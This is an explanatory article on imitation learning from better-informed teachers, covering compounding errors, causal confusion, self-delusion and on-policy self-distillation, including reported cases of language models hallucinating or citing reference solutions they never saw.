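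With no further training, the real robot walked on sand, mud, hiking trails and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials going down steps on a trail and in 80 per cent on piles of cement and pebbles. It had never encountered stairs, vegetation or sinking ground in the simulator.

### When it cannot, errors compound

Mammadov and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which the student could not recover what the teacher knew. In one, called TunnelVision, an agent crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles, and hitting one ends the run. The teacher sees all the surrounding cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to check other directions. Because the teacher never needs to turn, it never demonstrates turning.

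The teacher reached the goal every time, but a student that cloned its actions did so in only 12 per cent of runs. Small errors are enough to produce a figure like this. The shortest route has ten moves, and a student that moved safely 81 per cent of the time at each one would complete the route about 12 per cent of the time. In other tasks a mistake doesn't end the run, but it can take the student into situations that the teacher's runs never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Mammadov and colleagues cite a bound on the total loss of reward:

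$$V_{\text{teacher}}-V_{\text{student}}\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

V is the expected total reward, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. R_max is the largest reward possible in one step, and ε is an upper limit on the imitation loss. At γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the rest of the bound by 10,000. The bound describes the worst case, and most students will lose far less. But an imitation gap keeps ε above zero, so more training can't make the bound arbitrarily small.

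The usual remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches. It raised success only from 12 to 15 per cent in TunnelVision, where the student still received advice that depended on cells it could not see. In CollectHealth, a task set in a simulated 3D space, it raised success from 28 to 84 per cent. Imitating the informed teacher in TunnelVision also worked less well than reinforcement learning with no teacher, which solved the task in every run using only the student's own observations.

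A control experiment supports the explanation. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as their teachers, students trained with the same imitation methods matched or came close to the teachers' performance in all four tasks. The researchers' own method, which restricts the teacher to information that the student can recover, also nearly eliminated the gap.

### Human writers as informed teachers

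A language model fine-tuned on human answers is also imitating a teacher with extra information, where z is whatever the writer knows and the model does not. If a writer states a minor poet's year of birth, a model that has never learned the year can't reproduce the writer's reason for choosing it, but it can learn to answer such questions by confidently stating a date. Saying "I don't know" is like looking behind the door, because a well-informed teacher rarely needs to do either.

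Leo Gao made this argument in a 2021 forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A person with more common sense than the model will ask fewer questions than the model ought to, and the model will learn to ask as rarely as the person does. It then has to fill in the missing facts by guessing. Gao expresses this with an identity, which in the notation used here is

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{text}\mid z).$$

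Sampling from the average of many informed writers is equivalent to guessing a value of z and then writing as if one had observed it. In the lighthouse example, the student chose every step afresh and wandered. But a language model's earlier words become part of its input, and it continues as though its guess were true because such words in human texts usually reflected real knowledge.

Gao worried that this failure is hard to notice, because a model gives no sign when it makes up a fact it lacks. The problem can also arise when the model sees everything the person it imitates sees. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model imitating that person will use one less often than it needs to. If the model knows more than the person, it will collect information that it doesn't need. Gao argued this from principle and did not report an experiment.

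Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether a model already knew the answers. They found that fine-tuning on unknown facts made the model hallucinate more as it eventually learned them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93 per cent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high and finished at about 96 per cent.

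Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to interference between new facts and old ones, which makes this weaker support for Gao's argument than it appears. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by no more than 4 after training on the codes. Both versions trained the model to give answers it had no prior basis for, so they should have done similar damage if the cause were a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge. *PRISM* (2026) cites evidence of another mechanism, in which fine-tuning on facts that a model has stored only weakly leads it to give generic, plausible answers even when it has the right one stored.

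However, Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, while Gao's argument is about questions that it could never answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested something closer to Gao's argument. They split human-written answers into individual claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each claim to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but with different shares of claims that the model already knew. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

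| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims, as a share of those made | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet one refused 214 times and another only 4. The first could probably learn from its training set to answer when it knew something and refuse when it did not, while the other sets also contained confident claims about things the model did not know. This is the best evidence here for the knowledge-gap account of hallucination, although it comes from one model and one dataset. The answers in the 0 per cent set also contained fewer claims on average, and the results for 50 and 0 per cent hardly differ. The most reliable model also gave the fewest correct facts.

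Becker and colleagues also compared ways of removing the gap from ordinary fine-tuning data. Training on the original human answers left 36 per cent of biography claims supported. Replacing those answers with the base model's own gave 34 per cent, even though this teacher had no information that its student lacked. The base model also hallucinates, so a knowledge gap can't be the only source of hallucination. Wu and colleagues' 2025 method, which removes claims to which the model assigns low probability, reached 45 per cent. Becker and colleagues' own method, which removes claims the model fails to recall, reached 56 per cent, with 252 refusals.

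Gao expected reinforcement learning to reduce miscalibration, because an overconfident policy earns less reward. Becker and colleagues' measurements of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published versions from several training stages, fit this only partly. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31 per cent of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it refused 229, and 52 per cent of its claims were supported. Most of that change happened at an intermediate stage, when the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. On a broader benchmark of 500 real-world entities, the share of supported claims rose only from 77.9 to 78.5 per cent.

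## When the student sees a misleading cue: causal confusion

A student can also fail because it sees too much. De Haan and colleagues describe a driving network that learned to brake only when the brake light was on. In its training recordings, the light reflects a decision the expert has just made, and therefore how the expert judged the road. When the student drives, the light shows only what the student has just done.

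### The causal graph of a driver

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the previous moment (what the driver saw and did) has arrows to everything in the present view. A pedestrian is in the road now because she was there a moment ago, and the light is on because the driver had already pressed the brake. Only some parts of the present view have arrows to the expert's next action, including the pedestrian but not the light.

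The light and the braking still go together in the recordings because both depend on the previous moment, a common cause known as a confounder. The correlation holds as long as the expert is driving, so testing the network on more recordings won't reveal that it relies on the light.

A statistical analysis of the recordings may not reveal the misleading cue either. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The student saw the car's position and speed, plus the previous action as a misleading cue. The cue shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 for the two real causes. A standard method of causal discovery checks whether each input still helps to predict the action once the previous moment is known. None of the three did, because the previous position, speed and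 action determine all of them. By this test, nothing the expert saw would count as a cause of its actions. Finding the true causes therefore requires an intervention, such as switching the light on by hand.

### More input, worse policies

De Haan and colleagues compared two versions of each of five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version, the student could see the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

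Both kinds of student predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Students in the original version approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Students in the confounded version either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the student that saw the digit predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

The researchers planted these cues, but similar ones occur naturally in a record of the recent past. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that could not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

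### Learning many policies, then choosing one

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. Each of the n input variables may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A list G of n ones and zeros describes each graph, and multiplying the inputs by G hides the variables marked zero. In the first stage, a single network learns to imitate the expert under randomly chosen masks. It also receives G as an input, which indicates which variables are hidden. The trained network therefore contains a separate policy for each graph.

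The second stage looks for the right graph by intervention. In one version, the student plays whole episodes under different masks and records the total reward of each. A linear regression then estimates a weight w for each variable, showing how much its visibility adds to the reward, and the next masks come from

$$p(G)\ \propto\ \exp(w\cdot G).$$

Masks that hide the misleading cue lead to higher reward, so they are soon chosen most often. The 30 variables used in Pong allow about a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 30 weights. In the other version, the researchers find the situations in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and choose the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

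Choosing by reward closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and it identified the true causes. On Hopper, a rival method, GAIL, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. GAIL lets the student act and rewards it when a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. On Pong and UpNDown, the two-stage method matched a student that used the same compressed images but had never seen the digit.

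Asking the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

The method also needs inputs that keep causes separate from misleading cues. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained some of the misleading cue, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For images, another network has to separate the variables first, which is much harder for street scenes than for Pong.

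### The copycat problem

In most of these tests the misleading cue was the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies how this cue arises even when no one adds it deliberately. A student that sees only one camera frame can't tell how fast other cars are moving. Several frames can show their speed, but the difference between two frames also reveals what the driver just did.

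Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light and then driving off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the car starts. If the same policy drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the student can recover past actions from what it sees.

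To test for it, they trained students on two successive frames in six simulated robot tasks. They then measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In every task, the student's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and on Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. The more repetitive students also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. On HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, some students never started to move.

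Their remedy sets two parts of the student against another network, the adversary. An encoder turns the frames into a set of features, e, from which the rest of the student chooses an action. The adversary tries to recover the previous action from those features, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, because the previous action and the correct next one often have a lot in common. So the adversary also sees the correct next action, and the encoder maximises

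$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,\,a_t),$$

the adversary's remaining uncertainty about the previous action. Information that the two actions share is already available to the adversary, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry.

The table gives average rewards for four of the tasks, with DAgger for comparison.

| Task | Imitation, one frame | Imitation, two frames | Adversarial method | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
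|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

The second frame helped in all four tasks, so removing the history would have been a poor solution. The adversarial method kept the useful part of the history and needed no further interaction with the expert or the simulator. It did less well on Humanoid, scoring 671 compared with the expert's 4,963. Wen and colleagues also found no significant improvement with image inputs.

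Someone choosing between models in the usual way, by their error on held-out expert actions, would have rejected this remedy. On Hopper, the adversary made the student's error about ten times larger, but the reward rose from 293 to 683, even without the limit on information.

### Hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method for images that doesn't require anyone to know what the misleading cue is. In Pong, the scoreboard is enough to mislead a student, even with no planted digit. A policy trained with the scoreboard visible did badly when it was hidden, while a policy trained with it hidden played well either way.

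OREO first trains a network to describe each image as a grid of codes. Patches that show similar things, such as a paddle or part of the scoreboard, tend to get the same code. While the student learns to imitate, the method repeatedly picks about half the codes at random and hides every patch with those codes. The student can't rely on any one object, because that object is often missing. Hiding isolated points is less effective, since a digit on the scoreboard may still be readable.

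Ordinary imitation averaged 73 per cent of human performance on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, and OREO averaged 106. Hiding random square blocks, which requires no knowledge of objects, reached 92 per cent. The medians were much closer, at 44 per cent for ordinary imitation and 51 for OREO, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate on routes with moving obstacles from 18 to 30 per cent.

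OREO hides objects without identifying which ones matter. In Pong, it hides the ball as often as the scoreboard, which discourages the student from depending too heavily on either.

### Expert labels on the student's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger, which deals with misleading cues by changing the training data. The first student learns from the expert's runs. That student then acts, and the expert labels each situation the student reached with the action it would have taken. A new student learns from the original data and these labels together, and the cycle repeats. Early on, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a weak student doesn't spend time in situations a better one would never reach.

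In the brake-light example, the first student fails to brake for a pedestrian while the light is off, and the expert labels that moment "brake". After enough such labels, following the light no longer gives a low training error, so the student has to find something else that predicts braking.

Ross and colleagues compare how errors build up over a task of T steps. Let J be the expected total cost of a policy, with each step costing at most 1. For ordinary imitation,

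$$J_{\text{student}}\ \le\ J_{\text{expert}}+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the student's error rate in situations from the expert's runs. After enough rounds of DAgger,

$$J_{\text{student}}\ \le\ J_{\text{expert}}+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

ε_N is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the situations collected over all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With 100 steps, error rates of 1 per cent and u = 1, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100, the same as failing at every step. The second allows about 1, plus a constant. This advantage depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the two bounds grow equally fast.

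DAgger requires an expert who can label the situations the student gets into, so a human driver acting as the expert might have to respond to dangerous ones. It can also require many labels. De Haan and colleagues found that it took hundreds on confounded MountainCar and tens of thousands on confounded Hopper. The TunnelVision results showed that DAgger doesn't remove the imitation gap either.

### Wrong causes or shifted data?

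Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are due entirely to covariate shift, the problem DAgger was designed to solve, and not to mistaken causes. Covariate shift occurs when the learner's own actions lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

Spencer and colleagues first argue that a confounder causes lasting trouble when it is hidden. In de Haan and colleagues' benchmarks, however, the recordings contain the supposed confounder, which is the previous state and action. Spencer and colleagues therefore argue that with unlimited data covering every situation, and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary imitation would recover the expert's policy even if the student could see the brake light.

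The recordings include moments when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. If these make up 1 frame in 100, a student that follows the light is wrong on 1 per cent of the recorded frames. When the student drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. The light therefore stays off, and every moment that calls for braking is like those rare frames. On this account, the light is dangerous because it predicts braking well and responds to the student's actions, and the student gets the rare frames wrong because it has too little data or too simple a model.

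If the problem is shifted data, more demonstrations and a better model should close the gap without removing any input. But if the student has mistaken the cue for a cause of the expert's actions, it will remain prone to failure wherever the link between cue and action changes, however well it predicts the expert.

Spencer and colleagues tested the first prediction by adding the previous action to the input in seven standard tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, and training for longer than usual. The added input made little difference in most tasks. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a large effect, the score was −108 without the previous action and −105 with it. The largest drop was on Walker2d, from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores on that task varied so much between runs that the drop may mean little. These results are good evidence that some of the published failures came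 from weak training.

The results for GAIL are mixed. It trains the student on its own behaviour, so the shift should largely disappear, and de Haan and colleagues found that GAIL did about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) included the previous action and tested students in conditions that differed from training. In this confounded test, GAIL's average reward on Walker2d was 2,052, compared with 3,847 in the standard test. Letting the student simulate several possible actions before choosing one kept the reward at 3,891. A likely explanation is that acting during training teaches a student to cope with a cue as it appears in training, but not to ignore it, so a later change in the cue can still cause failure, as the causal account predicts.

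The diagnoses also support different remedies. Someone who blames mistaken causes will want to find the misleading input and remove or mask it. Spencer and colleagues keep every input and give more weight to the demonstrations that matter most to the student:

$$\text{weight}(s)=\frac{\text{share of the student's time spent in state } s}{\text{share of the expert's time spent in state } s}.$$

If starting to brake makes up 1 per cent of the expert's states and 10 per cent of the student's, demonstrations of it are given ten times the weight. The student's share is measured by running the student in a simulator, so the expert doesn't have to answer further questions. Spencer and colleagues prove that this reweighting makes the extra cost grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert visited every state the student reaches. If the expert never visited a state, there are no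 demonstrations of it to reweight, and only new expert labels will help. They reported no experimental gain, because ordinary imitation already left little to improve on their benchmarks. Both camps accept that DAgger works, so its success doesn't favour either diagnosis.

Spencer and colleagues concede that if something hidden influences the expert's actions, the student can do badly even with unlimited data. The copycat experiments come close to this, because their experts saw velocities and forces that the students did not. Spencer and colleagues ran no tests of this kind. They point out that a version of Wen and colleagues' method without the adversary often rivalled DAgger, which would suggest that a better model was enough. On Walker2d, that version scored 962, which is above DAgger's 701 with 100 queries but far below DAgger's 2,170 with 1,000.

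### When copying is the exact optimum

Similar failures have appeared in large pretrained models that control robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which such models tie their actions to a particular camera angle, or behave much the same when the wording of their instructions changes. It also analyses a case in which more data can't remove the incentive to copy.

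Their aim is to correct a robot on site without retraining the large model that controls it. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a small network learns to add a correction to the large model's action. If the large model commands a_b and the operator does a_h, the correction to learn is a_h − a_b. It seems natural to show the small network the action it is supposed to correct. Let Δ be its output and o what it observes. Its error is then

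$$\Delta(a_b,o)-(a_h-a_b)\;=\;\big[a_b+\Delta(a_b,o)\big]-a_h.$$

The expression in square brackets is the robot's complete action. Because the small network receives a_b as input, it can subtract it, so the bracketed expression can be any function of a_b and o. Learning the correction is therefore the same problem as imitating the operator from scratch.

Suppose the large model turns a joint to 10 degrees and the operator turns it to 12. The small network is meant to learn to add 2. It can instead learn from the images that the joint belongs at 12 degrees, and output 12 minus whatever the large model commanded. This fits the training data perfectly, but the large model's command cancels out, so nothing the large model learned affects the final action. More corrections don't rule this out, because the operator's command minus the large model's equals the correction in any set of data.

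To solve this, Guo and colleagues hide a_b from the small network and give it only the size of the large model's planned movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a correction network that received a_b reduced this to 40 per cent, while adding one that did not raised it to 95 per cent. These averages are rough because they come from only 10 trials. The network that received a_b did improve the pad's coverage of the target, from 39 to 51 per cent.

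On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, the full method raised success from 10 to 53 per cent with two hours of human corrections. Retraining the large model on the same corrections with a variant of DAgger reached 20 per cent. The comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of hiding a_b.

The proof shows that more data won't make the small network build on the large model, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy must be bad. A network that imitated the operator perfectly would do very well. The harm arises because a small network has to learn a whole task from a few corrections, which is the kind of shortage that Spencer and colleagues blame. Unlike in the brake-light problem, a_b means the same thing during training and in use.

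### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A further kind of confusion arises in the case that Spencer and colleagues concede, where the expert knows something hidden. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. It affects sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that came before, including their own earlier output.

In one example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from this expert, without being told where the prize is, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will win, although its true chance is one half.

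The model has treated its own choice as though the expert had made it. Let z be what the expert knows, a an action and o the observation that follows. Someone who watches the expert should update their beliefs by

$$P(z\mid a,o)\ \propto\ P(z)\,P(a\mid z)\,P(o\mid z,a).$$

The factor P(a | z) is there because the expert's choice reveals something about z. A model that acts without knowing z should leave this factor out and learn only from the result:

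$$P(z\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\ \propto\ P(z)\,P(o\mid z,a).$$

Another of their examples is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is the best, the chance of the expert pulling it and losing is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another arm is the best, that chance is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Each time it pulls arm 3 and loses, the deluded model therefore doubles the odds of arm 3 being the best against each other arm. The correct calculation compares only the chances of losing, 0.25 and 0.75, so it divides those odds by three.

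| Losing pulls of arm 3 | Belief that arm 3 is best, own pulls counted as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

The deluded model becomes more confident in arm 3 the more often it loses. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, although arm 1 was the best. Only one of the deluded model's three runs settled on arm 1, whereas all three runs that used the correct calculation came to favour it.

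The correct calculation doesn't remove the imitation gap, since the model still won't give up reward to look behind a door if the expert never did. But it no longer treats its guess as a known fact, and it can switch to a different guess when the results are bad.

Self-delusion disappears if z is in the model's input, because the model's own actions then can't change its estimate of z. It becomes negligible if the observations soon make z clear, and it doesn't arise if no hidden factor links the expert's actions to what follows. A language model often lacks these protections. Its context contains both its own words and the user's, and nothing in its architecture marks the first as choices and the second as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that offers cheeseburgers and soon offers them again, even after the customer says the menu has only tacos.

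Training can also teach a model to discount its own actions. After the model acts, an expert who knows z shows what the expert would have done. The model learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's own action. The model's past actions therefore no longer carry any information about z, and it learns not to infer anything from them. This procedure is almost the same as DAgger but is used for a different reason. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert has hidden knowledge, the bias of ordinary imitation remains no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has.

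Recorded demonstrations can't generally replace the live expert. As soon as the model chooses differently from the recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have known a different z. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and argued that solving it would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

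## Language models taught by a copy that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) works much like DAgger, but the expert is a copy of the language model that has read the solution. Three versions appeared in January 2026, each with higher reported scores than standard training. However, models trained this way can start to cite solutions they were not given.

### One round of training

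Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named OPSD in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and tested it on competition mathematics. The student receives a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher receives the same problem, a reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which is 14 at x = 2) and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach.

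The researchers put the student's answer after the teacher's prompt and run the model over it once, so the teacher never writes a solution itself. This gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer. The vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so each position has that many pairs of teacher and student probabilities to compare.

Let x be the problem, y the student's answer and y_{<n} the part of the answer before position n. The loss is the average divergence between teacher and student along the answer:

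$$L=\mathbb E_{(x,z)}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac1{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<n})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

To reduce this loss, training adjusts the student's score for each possible token v in proportion to

$$\pi_T(v\mid x,z,y_{<n})-\pi(v\mid x,y_{<n}).$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the student's score for that token rises in proportion to the difference, 0.3. Training updates only the student. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the teacher keeps the weights that the model had before training.

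The student gets this feedback at every token, even when its final answer is wrong. The loss does not depend on whether that answer is correct, so the student learns to write what the teacher would have written, whether or not that leads to a correct solution.

Much of the difference between teacher and student was in style. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical terms and style words such as "so", "wait" and "maybe". On the smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 at style words and 0.14 at mathematical terms. They therefore capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to the loss, which made training more stable.

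### What the three versions achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions and with GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 12 attempts per problem.

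| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best scores | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best scores" columns overstate how well both methods did. They take the best point in training separately for each competition, so no single 4B model scored 63.6. After 100 steps of OPSD, the 4B model was only 0.2 points better than before training, so the result is convincing only for the smallest model. Two of the three tests come from AIME competitions. Robert and Qader point out that an AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points.

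OPSD needs much less text than GRPO. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. But Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2, because OPSD also has to run the teacher.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on the student's attempt as the privileged information. Their method is called SDPO. If a program crashes, the teacher sees the error message. If another of the student's attempts at the same problem succeeded, the teacher sees that attempt. The credit for each token v is

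$$A(v)=\log\frac{\pi_T(v\mid x,z,y_{<n})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<n})},$$

which is negative when the feedback makes the token look worse. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.02 has a credit of −3.2. In one example, the model wrote a function listing the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher objected to only a few tokens, at the point of the mistake, although it had not seen a corrected program.

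On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an attempt succeeded, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten combinations of model and subject, but most of its average lead came from Olmo 3 on chemistry, where it scored 80.0 and GRPO at most 57.5.

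*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents SDFT, a method meant to teach models new skills without losing old ones. SDFT shows the teacher an expert's response and tells it to write its own. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42 per cent of the time without the expert's response and every time with it. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations, found valid reasoning in all of them and concluded that the teacher was reconstructing the reasoning. But a model that copies an answer can also write a valid explanation for it, so the explanations can't show whether the teacher derived its answers or copied them.

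SDFT depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3B model, but four points better with a 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. It also preserved the model's other abilities better, but it needed about 2.5 times as much computation and took about four times as long.

The methods also differ in how they update the teacher and compare it with the student.

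| Method | What only the teacher sees | Teacher's weights | Divergence used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A worked solution | Those of the starting model | Forward KL, with a cap |
| SDPO | Feedback or a successful attempt | A running average of the student's, or a blend with the starting model | Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric measure |
| SDFT | An expert's response or a text | Usually a running average of the student's | Forward KL |

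### Citing a solution that isn't there

Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that their students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", even though their prompts contained no text or example. These openings made sense only for the teacher, which had both. The researchers stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which did not reduce accuracy. They call this a heuristic fix and regard a more principled one as an open problem.

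A more harmful case is the model that Yang and colleagues found doubting its own calculation of whether a sample mean was within a dollar of the population mean. The model wrote that the reference solution used nine values, so it assumed that the sample contained nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", and started again.

To measure how this develops, they trained models for 100 steps and recorded how often the model referred to information it didn't have, its accuracy on validation problems, and the divergence between teacher and student. Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. Its teacher saw solutions written by a much larger model and checked by the researchers.

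Leakage rose throughout the run, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence dropped briefly and then stayed close to its starting value, whereas it fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model with no privileged information. On five image-reasoning benchmarks, OPSD averaged 52.5 per cent, only a point above the untrained model, and GRPO averaged 53.9.

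They also tested whether giving the student less of the teacher's prediction would prevent leakage. One variant kept only the teacher's most likely token, and another restricted the target to the student's most likely token. Both still leaked, but the first leaked more than full OPSD and the second leaked least.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, saw similar behaviour in a text-only model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They derived three kinds of help from worked solutions to 725 competition problems. In the table below, the middle column shows how many of those problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts with the help in its prompt. The last column shows a student's AIME 2025 score after learning from a teacher given that help.

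| Help | Problems solved with help | Student's score without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

A drop of ten points on AIME is only three problems, so we can't use these scores to rank the kinds of help. But better-informed teachers clearly did not produce better students here. During the test, students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although they saw only the questions.

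Du and colleagues then examined what the teacher would write where it disagreed most with the student. They gave the teacher another kind of help, a diagram of the solution's steps and their order, which its prompt called a private reasoning DAG (directed acyclic graph). They selected positions where the teacher's probability for the student's token differed from the student's own by a factor of at least 7.4, and let the teacher continue from there.

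Within 16 tokens, the teacher's continuations contained 507 explicit references to the private material and 64 recognisable attempts to correct a mistake. The student was learning from this text at these positions, but the counts don't measure how often students leaked. In the researchers' measurements with other help, such positions made up about 1 per cent of tokens but a third of the total disagreement.

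### Yang and colleagues' explanation

Yang and colleagues attribute leakage to the loss function itself. They start from the loss floor described earlier, which is the mutual information that remains even when the student matches the averaged teacher perfectly.

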